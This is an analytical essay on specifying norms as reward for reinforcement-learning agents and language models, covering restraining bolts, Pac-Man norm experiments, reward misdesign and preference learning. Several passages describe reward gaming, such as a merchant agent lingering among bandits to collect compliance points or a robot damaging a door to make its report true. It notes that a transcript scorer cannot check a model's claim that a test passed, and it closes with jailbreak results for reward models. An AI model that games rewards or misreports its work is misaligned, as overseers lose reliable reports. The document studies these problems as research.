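*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses this procedure to let one party impose rules on another's agent. In its example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and an authority wants it to give every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot's sensors don't record guests' ages or what they have already received. A separate system, the restraining bolt, observes these facts, runs the automata and gives the robot extra rewards for satisfying the rules.

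The bolt also sends the robot the current state of each automaton, because the robot, like the courier, needs this memory to choose its actions. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards with standard methods, even if no one specifies how the robot's observations of the party relate to the bolt's.

Emery Neufeld took a different approach in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), adding a second reward function that punishes norm violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes how such an agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future violations, such as reaching a state with a red fence when fences must be white. The agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then uses task reward to choose among them.

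One approach uses a theorem prover to work out which norms apply and whether the agent has broken them. Neufeld (2024) analysed and improved this technique in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. But running a prover at every new state during training takes a lot of computation, whereas an automaton only looks up its next state in a table. The approach also doesn't cover norms about timing.

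### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found a problem with using the original restraining bolt for norms. An agent complies with "don't take wood from trees" at every step when it isn't taking wood, even when no trees are nearby. If it earns a reward for each of these steps, it can earn more by making the run last longer.

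In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it to a market. It also earns r points for each step on which it obeys the ban on taking wood. Later rewards have a discount of 0.9 per step. Taking wood brings 50 points immediately and 100 points six steps later, so to stop the merchant, r must be greater than

50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1.

But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits, trying and failing to escape. After 15 attempts, the run ends and the merchant loses 50 points. Staying gives it five more steps of reward for compliance than going to market. For the market to be the better choice, r must be less than about 60.0. No value of r meets both this requirement and the earlier one.

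Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations and give no reward for compliance. In the same example, any penalty above about 103.1 stops the merchant from taking wood. Staying with the bandits now loses 50 points and brings no reward, so the merchant goes to market.

This method also handles duties that arise after a breach, such as the courier's duty to report damage. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. If a designer combines "don't damage the door" and "report any damage" into one formula that must hold throughout, damaging the door makes the formula false, and reporting can't make it true again. With a separate automaton and penalty for each norm, the courier still has a reason to report.

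In a larger version of the merchant's world, the researchers penalized the merchant 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked there. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although the dangerous route had more resources.

They chose these penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) describes an algorithm that calculates the smallest sufficient penalties once somebody has ranked the norms. For the same two norms, the algorithm gave penalties of 2.9 and 67.7.

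The calculation can take a lot of time and memory because it has to find the policies that are optimal for different combinations of penalties. For another pair of norms, about reaching the market before sunset and avoiding danger, it took about 2.5 hours and used up to 256 GB of memory. Adding norms also multiplies the number of states. Ten norms whose automata have three states each can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, memory states for every environment state, although many of these combinations may never occur.

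### Norms in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, used neural networks to avoid storing a separate estimate for every state. They tested the method on Pac-Man, in a small maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man earns 10 points per pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating either of the two power pellets lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. The maximum score is 1,795, of which 800 comes from ghosts, so a Pac-Man that eats no ghosts can score at most 995.

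The researchers combined these norms in different ways:

- Vegan: eat no ghosts.
- Vegetarian: eat no ghosts except the blue one.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn.

The vegan and vegetarian norms are the easier tests because a single step can show a violation. The hungry norm requires the automaton to store whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost. When Pac-Man is also meant to be vegan, the pause norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is one that applies when another obligation has been violated.

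The networks received 83 facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, along with the state of each automaton. The researchers compared a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. They trained agents for up to 20 million steps to find out how much training each set of norms needed.

For each set, they then tried 100 combinations of penalties, ranging from 50 to 5,000 points per violation, and trained five agents with each. A run of 20 million steps took about 5 hours on one processor core, so searching one set with runs of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. They chose between the combinations with a formula that gave the most weight to the norms they had ranked highest. Finally, they trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games.

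| Norms | Method | Average violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | Vegan 3.71, hungry 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | Vegan 3.64, hungry 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | Vegan 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | Vegetarian 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | Hungry 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | Hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
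| Hungry and vegan | DQN | Hungry 0.406, vegan 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | Hungry 0.033, vegan 1.10, pause 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The first two rows show how often agents trained without norms broke them. The vegan agents almost never ate a ghost, and they scored lower mostly because of the norm, since 869 is close to the maximum of 995.

The hungry and vegan norms conflict, and the researchers gave the hungry norm priority, so the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost before the deadline. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in fewer than 4% of games. DQN missed the deadline in about 41% of games and rarely won. Both methods used the same kind of reward and automata, so whether an agent can learn from a history-dependent reward also depends on the learning method.

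Neufeld and colleagues repeated some of the tests with agents that saw the screen as an image. These agents learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately, but did not learn good policies for the combinations. The researchers attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. The agents failed even though the network had access to the automaton's state. Adding the right memory makes a delayed reward Markov, but doesn't necessarily make it easy to learn from.

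All these agents also received exact information from the game about when Pac-Man ate a ghost and which colour the ghost was. A household robot might not have such reliable information. It would have to recognise a broken glass with a vision system, whose mistakes would lead to undeserved penalties and missed breaches.

### Goals about endless runs

The norms so far apply to runs that end. Temporal logic can also express goals for endless runs, and some of these can't be learned with the usual guarantee. That guarantee is that an algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps that can be calculated without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022) that this is possible only for formulas whose truth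 is settled within a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a robot's goal is to eventually reach its charger. One of two buttons opens the door to the charger and the other locks it forever, but each press has a one-in-a-million chance of doing anything. Pressing the right button forever succeeds with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one never succeeds. After 10,000 presses, there is a 99% chance that nothing has happened and the robot still can't tell the buttons apart. More presses would help in this environment, but the chance could be one in a trillion in another, so no fixed number of presses is enough for every environment.

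With a deadline of 1,000 presses, even the best policy succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong button hardly matters. Similarly, with a discount of 0.9 per step, rewards more than 66 steps away make up less than 0.1% of the maximum total, so the agent can ignore them and still be nearly optimal.

However, discounting can change the goal. Suppose a robot must never damage a door, and it loses 1 point the first time it does. One route has a 10% chance of immediate damage and is safe afterwards. Another always leads to damage, but only after 50 steps. With a discount of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 on the first route and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, on the second. The robot therefore takes the second route, where it is certain to damage the door. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it increases both losses by the same factor. A discount closer to 1 would fix this case, but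 the problem would return if the damage came late enough.

Rajeev Alur and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that certain kinds of translation from temporal logic to reward don't exist when the environment's probabilities are unknown. They also prove that, for goals about never doing something over an endless run, no algorithm can offer the kind of guarantee that Yang and colleagues consider. Any agent with a fixed deadline, such as a kitchen robot whose duties end each evening, avoids these problems.

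### Scoring a language model's transcript

Developers of language models already use history-dependent reward on a large scale. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the history is the user's prompt plus everything written so far. In a common form of training, a program or a second model scores the finished transcript.

R1-Zero was trained with a reward for correct answers, which depends on history because whether "12" is correct depends on the problem at the start of the transcript. A scorer can also apply norms that link distant parts of a conversation. If a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine and later signs off politely, its last message may be the same whether or not it corrected the mistake in between. A scorer that reads the whole transcript can tell these cases apart and penalise the model only when it didn't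 correct the mistake.

With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no table could hold a score for each. But the scorer only has to calculate a number for each transcript it receives. The model doesn't need a separate automaton to track the history either, because it chooses each token after processing the text so far. As long as the conversation fits in the model's context window, its state contains the history.

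The model can learn from so few of the possible transcripts because a change to its network that improves one answer usually affects its answers to similar questions too. This works only if the reward has some regularity. If the scores were an arbitrary function of the transcript, learning from one transcript would not help with another.

Delay is still a problem because the model may receive one score for thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's method generates several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If one answer out of four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the others less likely. A useful step in a wrong answer becomes less likely too, unless the updates from other answers offset this.

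If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about an 85% chance of failing every attempt in a group of 16. Transcript scoring therefore works best when earlier training has made success reasonably common.

This reward can also be described as Markov if we treat the whole response as one action. OpenAI's researchers described their training of InstructGPT in roughly this way in 2022. The model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. The reward is the same, and only the division into steps has changed. The scorer still has to read the whole response, and the model still has to produce it token by token.

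The scorer is also limited to what the transcript contains. If a model writes that it ran a test and the test passed, the scorer can't verify this unless the transcript includes a reliable record of the test.

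## Must the designer already know how norms and tasks trade off?

Even a complete record of what a robot did doesn't settle how many points it should lose for breaking a norm. Somebody has to decide that. According to the relocation objection, this decision is the hard part of getting a machine to follow norms, and history-dependent reward does nothing to help with it. The argument runs as follows:

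1. To write a history-dependent reward that expresses a goal, a designer needs a utility for every history, or a rule that produces one.
2. These utilities already rank every combination of task success and norm breach, and every gamble between such combinations.
3. The reward is the change in utility at each step, so it contains no information about norms that the utilities lack.
4. Therefore, a designer who doesn't know how the norms and the task trade off can't write the reward, and a designer who does know learns nothing about norms by writing it.

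The third premise is simple arithmetic. Adding up the courier robot's rewards along any history gives the utility of that history, so anyone who has either the rewards or the utilities can work out the other. The first premise is less secure, because a designer may be able to write a good enough reward without knowing the exact utilities.

### What the courier's owner had to decide

The courier's owner gave a utility of 1 to going the long way and staying silent, 0.6 to damaging the door and reporting it, 0.4 to making a false report, and 0 to hiding damage. These utilities specify much more than the norm "report any damage" does. For example, they rank damaging the door and reporting it above making a false report about an undamaged door, which the norm alone doesn't do.

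The owner may never have thought about that comparison, but it can affect the robot. Suppose the robot reports damage every time early in training, because it hasn't yet learned when to stay silent. It earns 0.6 if it takes the shortcut and damages the door, and 0.4 if it goes the long way, so it has an incentive to damage the door and make its report true. If the owner swaps the two numbers, this incentive disappears, and honest reporting is still the best policy.

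The gaps between the utilities matter when the robot isn't sure what happened. Suppose it feels a bump and there is a probability q that it damaged the door. The expected utility is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) if it reports and 1 − q if it stays silent, so it should report when q is above 0.5.

Now suppose the owner had given 1 to the long way with silence, 0.01 to reported damage, and 0 to both a false report and hidden damage. The robot should still go the long way if it can, report damage it knows about, and make no false reports. But if it bumps the door and the probability of damage is q, a report is worth 0.01q and silence 1 − q, so it should stay silent unless it is about 99% sure that it damaged the door.

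Both sets of numbers fit the instruction "report damage, and don't make false reports". If the robot always knows what it did, either set works, as does any other that ranks taking the long way and staying silent first, and reported damage above hidden damage. The owner can then write an adequate reward without knowing the exact trade-off. The objection is stronger when the robot is uncertain, or when it can do more of its task by taking a greater risk of breaking a norm.

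### Defining a task and expressing it

Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. They separate the task-definition question (what is a task?) from the task-expression question (what kind of signal can convey the task to Bob?), and suggest treating reward as an answer only to the second. If they are right, the relocation objection correctly describes what reward does, but failing to define the task is not a flaw in reward, because reward was only meant to convey it.

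Alice can also define a task without assigning numerical values. She can list the acceptable policies, or she can say that some policies or trajectories are better than others and leave the rest unranked. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. Such a ranking can cover cases that the instruction "reach the goal quickly" leaves open, such as whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

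Abel and colleagues' algorithms then look for a Markov reward that fits what Alice provided. A similar program could save the courier's owner some work by finding utilities that agree with a few comparisons the owner makes between histories. But those comparisons don't include how the owner feels about gambles, so the program has to fill that in. It might choose 0.01 for reported damage as easily as 0.6, and with 0.01 the robot would keep quiet until it was 99% sure.

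It can also be hard for the owner to give the numbers directly. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Michael Littman and others call it challenging to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall".

### Designers who knew what they wanted

Studies of hand-written rewards suggest that a reward is not easy to write even when designers know their preferences, although the relocation objection can give the opposite impression.

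Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. For nine of those papers, they could estimate the total reward in two cases: the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the crash than to staying parked.

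A reward can rank outcomes differently from how its designers would. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 4 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it has earned 5 points and lost 4, so it finishes with 1 point. Staying parked would have earned 0, but the designers would presumably have preferred it.

A penalty of 10 points would correct the order, since the crash would then total −5. But Knox and colleagues also considered how often a car could crash before it scored lower than a parked car. With a penalty of 10, one successful trip offsets two crashes (10 − 5 − 5 = 0). These three trips cover 20 kilometres, so a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres scores the same as a parked one. If the designer wants at least a million kilometres between collisions, the penalty has to be a million points.

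By this test, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver, whose crash rate the researchers roughly estimated. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

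A designer might excuse a small penalty because a car that has just started learning crashes often, and if it loses a million points for each crash, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a good driving policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

But this means that a designer may choose a penalty because it helps the car learn, even if it doesn't reflect how bad a crash is. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards said they had adjusted them by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. The final numbers depended on what worked with a particular algorithm, so we can't read them as the designers' considered view of how to trade safety against progress.

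In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues ran an experiment that separates defining a task from expressing it especially clearly. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid. The agent had to eat on as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

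The researchers had told the participants that they would measure success by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. A participant could have copied this measure by giving 1 point when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 when it was, and the available algorithms could learn from that reward. Yet 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that made the wrong policy optimal in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

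One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting reward was:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and drink forever. The agent stays hungry but keeps collecting 0.3 points. If it goes for food, it may become thirsty and have to walk back, losing 1 point per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each condition was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

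Designers can make the same mistake with norms, as with the merchant that did best by staying among bandits and collecting points for compliance.

The experiment used one small task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, so the error rate may not apply to professional teams. But professional teams usually have a harder job, because nobody gives them an exact measure of success.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether rewards that work well in one setup work well in another. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed after training with each one, then changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). If a company adjusts a norm penalty until its robot behaves well, the penalty may stop working when the company changes the learning algorithm,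 even if nobody's view of the norm has changed.

### A priority that the formula reverses

For example, *EvoIdeator* (2026) trained a small language model to propose scientific ideas, and a second model judged each idea against nine criteria. The five primary criteria, which included feasibility and a sound method, were supposed to take strict priority over the four secondary ones, which included good writing and the right length.

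The published formula combines these judgements into one number. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number of criteria it meets out of all nine. The table compares this with a simple alternative that gives 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Published reward | Alternative reward |
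|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Under the published formula, an idea that meets only two primary criteria can get a higher reward than one that meets all nine criteria. If an idea already meets all the secondary criteria, improving it from three primary criteria to four lowers its reward from 7 to 4. Under the alternative, an extra primary criterion always counts for more than the four secondary criteria combined, which add at most 4 points. The alternative expresses the researchers' priority between individual ideas, but not a strict priority between gambles, which no scalar reward can express.

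The training still seems to have helped. After one round of feedback, the trained model scored higher than the original model on all five primary criteria, although some of the differences were small. One likely reason is that its revised ideas met only about 3.2 primary criteria on average, according to the judge that scored the final results. For ideas that meet three or fewer, the formula counts every criterion equally, so meeting more of the primary ones still increases the reward.

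Here the preference was a short, explicit priority order, and the reward was a two-line formula that anyone could check with a few examples. A reward that covers many norms over long histories gives a designer far more opportunities to make this kind of mistake. Writing norms as a reward can therefore easily lose information about them, and it can't add any.

### Does the objection refute either hypothesis?

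The relocation objection doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because it assumes that the designer's preferences can be expressed as utilities over histories. If they can, there is a reward that expresses them. The hypothesis can be true even if that reward is hard to find, or if looking for it doesn't help the designer work out what to want.

It also doesn't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues think several rewards are usually easier to specify than one, but they accept that such practical points don't count against a theoretical claim.

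The objection does count against the more ambitious hope that a designer could avoid difficult questions about norms by leaving them to reward maximisation. The reward can take norms into account only after someone has decided how much each norm matters and in which circumstances.

Most other ways of specifying norms have the same problem. If a company gives its robot a written rulebook, somebody has to decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict. If it translates its norms into automata, somebody has to set the penalties. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer vector reward unless vector reward makes the decision easier, or lets people make it at a better time.

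### Choosing after training

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that the agent they recommend still has to turn several numbers into one. But the agent does this internally, after receiving the separate rewards.

This allows an agent to learn several policies for different trade-offs and let its owner choose between them. Suppose a delivery robot has learned these three:

| Policy | Deliveries per week | Scuffed walls per week |
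|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 6 |
| Careful | 190 | 1 |
| Very careful | 150 | 0 |

Before training, the owner might have no idea how many deliveries to give up to avoid one scuffed wall. After seeing the table, the owner may find the choice easy, since the careful policy avoids five of the six scuffs and gives up only ten deliveries. This policy is the best of the three for any penalty between 2 and 40 deliveries per scuff, so the owner can choose it without knowing where in that range the right penalty lies.

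The table also shows why penalties can be hard to adjust. If the designer raises the penalty from 1.9 deliveries to 2.1, the number of scuffs falls from six to one. Raising it from 2.1 to 39 changes nothing. A designer who tries 0.5, 1 and 1.5 will see no improvement and may conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of trade-off in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agents had a main task and a second objective, to avoid unwanted side effects. They measured side effects with a potential, a number attached to each state. Each step is scored by how much it changes that number, so an agent that moves something and later puts it back can cancel the impact. They compared several non-linear ways of combining the two objectives.

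They later reported that, on some problems, finding a safe policy took much more time and effort with single-objective agents than with multi-objective ones. This supports their claim that vector reward is easier to work with. But they favour that approach, and they tested only a few problems with one kind of safety objective, so the result isn't strong evidence about norms in general.

Choosing later also helps when circumstances change, as with the kitchen robot's courtesy threshold. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned policies for many combinations of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and can switch policies immediately if fuel becomes much more expensive. Similarly, if scuffed walls become unacceptable in the delivery robot's building, the owner can switch to the very careful policy that day.

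A third advantage of a vector reward is that someone other than the engineers can choose the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers who build a system are usually not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how others use it. They can measure deliveries and scuffs separately and let the building's managers decide how to weigh them. If the engineers use a single reward instead, they may make that decision themselves when they set a penalty, perhaps without telling anyone.

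### What this flexibility costs

The extra computation needed to learn about many trade-offs grows with the number of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues also note that researchers have spent much less time improving these methods, especially for large problems that require neural networks.

A recent experiment suggests that an agent can learn to switch objectives without collecting new experience for each one. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained simulated robots whose rewards had several components, such as progress on a task and a penalty for movement. The robots collected all their experience while pursuing one main objective. During training, the researchers recalculated the rewards for this experience under other objectives and told the robots which objective applied. After training, the researchers could change the objective without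 training the robots further.

They tested this on objectives with different running speeds, standing heights and limits on effort. Their method raised the average score from 0.26 for an ordinary agent to 0.58, close to the score of an agent that had explored under many objectives and had three times as much experience.

However, the agents did worse as the request moved further from the main objective. This makes sense, because a robot that has always run fast has little experience of walking slowly. Letting the agents explore under several objectives made them more flexible but worse at the main one. For a delivery robot, this could mean that an owner can make a small change to how it treats walls immediately, but needs to plan for a very different level of care before training. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't include any social or legal norms.

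Even with more training, an agent can offer a trade-off only between things that someone decided to measure. If nobody counted how often the robot blocked wheelchair users, the owner can't choose a policy that does so less often, and might not even know that the careful policy blocks them more often.

### The scalar side's reply

A defender of scalar reward can say that the owner must still rank the policies eventually. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so by choosing the careful policy, the owner ranks it above the other two. Vector reward lets the owner delay this judgement and make it with better information, but it is still the kind of judgement that the relocation objection was about.

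Work on multi-objective methods supports this reply. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes combining several values into one as a focus of research in the field, although some methods compare the separate values directly. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), the agent prioritizes its main task over avoiding side effects. The method also requires a slack, which is how far performance on the main task may fall below its best in order to reduce side effects. If the best policy makes 200 deliveries and the slack is 10, the robot may make as few as 190. Somebody has to choose the slack, which requires judging how the task and the norm trade off.

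Scalar reward can also allow for changes of mind. Knox and colleagues mention that a car's observations could include information about whose interests matter in the current setting, such as the region it is driving in, so that one reward function could cover every setting. The delivery robot's history could likewise include a message from the building's managers giving the current penalty for a scuff. The reward would depend on that message, and a robot trained with many messages could adjust when a new one arrived. Nauman and colleagues' agents already work much like this, since they maximise one number at a time and receive a description of how to calculate it.

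The main practical advantage of vector reward is that it keeps the separate measurements. Suppose one robot makes 10 deliveries but loses 6 points for scuffing a wall, while another makes 4 deliveries and scuffs nothing. Both have a total of 4. If the managers raise the penalty to 8, the first robot's total should fall to 2, but an agent that stored only the totals can't tell which one to lower. As with the kitchen robot, storing the histories or the separate components solves this, so much of the difference between the two approaches disappears.

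The difference is larger when no scalar reward can express the owner's goal, as with a limit on the average number of breaches across all possible runs. An agent with separate rewards can pursue such a goal directly, but the owner still has to choose the limit.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent with separate objectives could also recognise when it faces a trade-off unlike any in its training, and then ask a person or shut down safely. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises it as an animal, but has never weighed an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If there is time, it can stop and wait for instructions. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once, and people can only review afterwards whether it chose what they would have wanted.

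## Does learning the reward from human judgements remove the designer's burden?

Learning the reward from people's judgements removes part of the burden. A designer no longer has to put numbers on a trade-off, but somebody still has to decide who judges, what they compare and what happens when they disagree.

The kitchen robot's owners may not know how many points to deduct for a hidden breakage. But suppose they watch recordings of two evenings. In one, the robot leaves the kitchen spotless but hides a broken glass. In the other, it leaves a few dirty plates but reports the breakage. The owners can probably say which evening they prefer. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest in *Reward is enough* that human feedback can express fuzzy goals such as "I'll know it when I see it".

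Learning the reward from human judgements is the strongest reply to the relocation objection, which says that a designer needs the preference before writing the reward. The owners have a preference in the sense that they can apply it to particular cases, but they lack a formula for it. A program may be able to find one.

### Scoring whole episodes

Most programs of this kind use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each episode a score R and assumes that people choose episode A over episode B with probability

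P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

If the honest evening has a score of 2 and the dishonest one has a score of 0, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same result, because only the difference matters. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

Reward learning starts from people's choices between episodes and adjusts a neural network, called a reward model, until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. The network can then score episodes that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent, often a chatbot, to maximise these scores.

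If the reward model reads the whole episode, its score is a history-dependent reward. But some reward models only add up scores for single steps. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots using networks that score each state and action, and they add up these scores over a stretch of behaviour. Unless the state includes a record of the past, the reward is Markov.

Such a model can't learn what the courier robot's owner wants, because the better act at the desk depends on the route. If the owner compares reporting with silence equally often after each route, the best fit gives both acts the same reward. The model then predicts a 50% chance for every choice, although the owner always prefers the same act after a given route. More comparisons won't help, so the designer still has to notice that the damage bit is missing.

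### How much comparisons reveal

Even with the right memory, ranking the histories isn't enough to determine the trade-off. The courier's original utilities were 0.6 for reported damage, 0.4 for a false report and 0 for hidden damage, but utilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would give the same ranking. With these new utilities, the robot would stay silent about a bump unless it was almost certain of damage. If the owner always answers consistently, comparisons between these histories can't distinguish the two sets, however many the owner makes.

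Inconsistent answers can carry more information than consistent ones, because their frequencies depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the Bradley–Terry scores are five times the utilities, the owner would choose reported damage over hidden damage about 95% of the time with the original numbers and about 52% of the time with the new ones.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much can be learned about a Markov reward from unlimited data of different kinds. Comparisons between complete episodes, with Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward except that it can be moved between steps in ways that don't change how episodes compare, and can take any value on transitions the agent can never reach. Neither ambiguity affects which policy is best in the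 same environment. Comparisons without noise provide less information about the reward, and may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random.

But this relies on people making more mistakes when two options are closer in value. An owner might choose a £10 refund over a £9 refund every time, although the difference hardly matters to them. Because the choices are so consistent, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would assign the two refunds very different values. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real data is unlikely to fit it perfectly.

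Asking people to compare gambles would avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues show that such preferences determine the reward except for its scale and the two harmless kinds of doubt. But this is close to asking the owner for the utilities directly, because the owner would have to answer questions like "Would you accept a 60% chance of perfect conduct and a 40% chance of hidden damage instead of reported damage?"

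The doubt matters more when the environment changes, especially if the program learned from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose pushing a door opens it cleanly half the time and scuffs it the other half. One reward gives 4 points for a clean opening and −4 for a scuff, and a second reverses these values. Both average zero per push, so an expert would behave identically under either. In a new building where 90% of pushes cause scuffs, the first reward averages −3.2 and the second averages 3.2. Raters who compare episodes can rule out the second reward because they see the scuffs. But they can't rule out a bad reward for something that never happens in training, such as the robot blocking a staircase when the training building has no stairs.

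### When raters disagree

So far, all the comparisons have come from one person. Suppose a clinic's delivery robot can park in the corridor or wait in a bay. Staff, who make up 60% of the raters, prefer the corridor because it saves them a short walk. The other 40% are patients, who prefer the bay because many of them use wheelchairs and can't get past the robot when it's in the corridor.

Suppose the corridor is worth 1 more than the bay to each member of staff and 5 less to each patient. The corridor is then worse on average by 1.4 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5). But 60% of the choices favour it, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than the bay. If patients lost only 1 from the corridor, it would be better on average by 0.2, but everyone would make the same choices. So the data can't show which option has the higher average value.

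*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this is a general problem. The paper defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as whether a rater is a patient. With hidden context, no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The reward model does rank them correctly in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

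They also prove which order Bradley–Terry learning produces instead. If every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the designer chooses. Suppose the designer adds a third option, in which the robot waits in the bay but beeps constantly. Everyone prefers the quiet bay to the beeping one, and patients still like the corridor least.

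| Option | Against corridor | Against quiet bay | Against beeping bay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Quiet bay | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Beeping bay | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding the beeping robot has reversed the result, so the quiet bay now ranks first, even though nobody wants the robot and nobody has changed their mind about the corridor.

Staff could reverse the ranking again by lying. If they claimed to prefer beeping to quiet, the quiet bay would win 40% of its comparisons against each alternative, so its average would fall below the corridor's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

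Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful chatbot response in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

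| Training data and method | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
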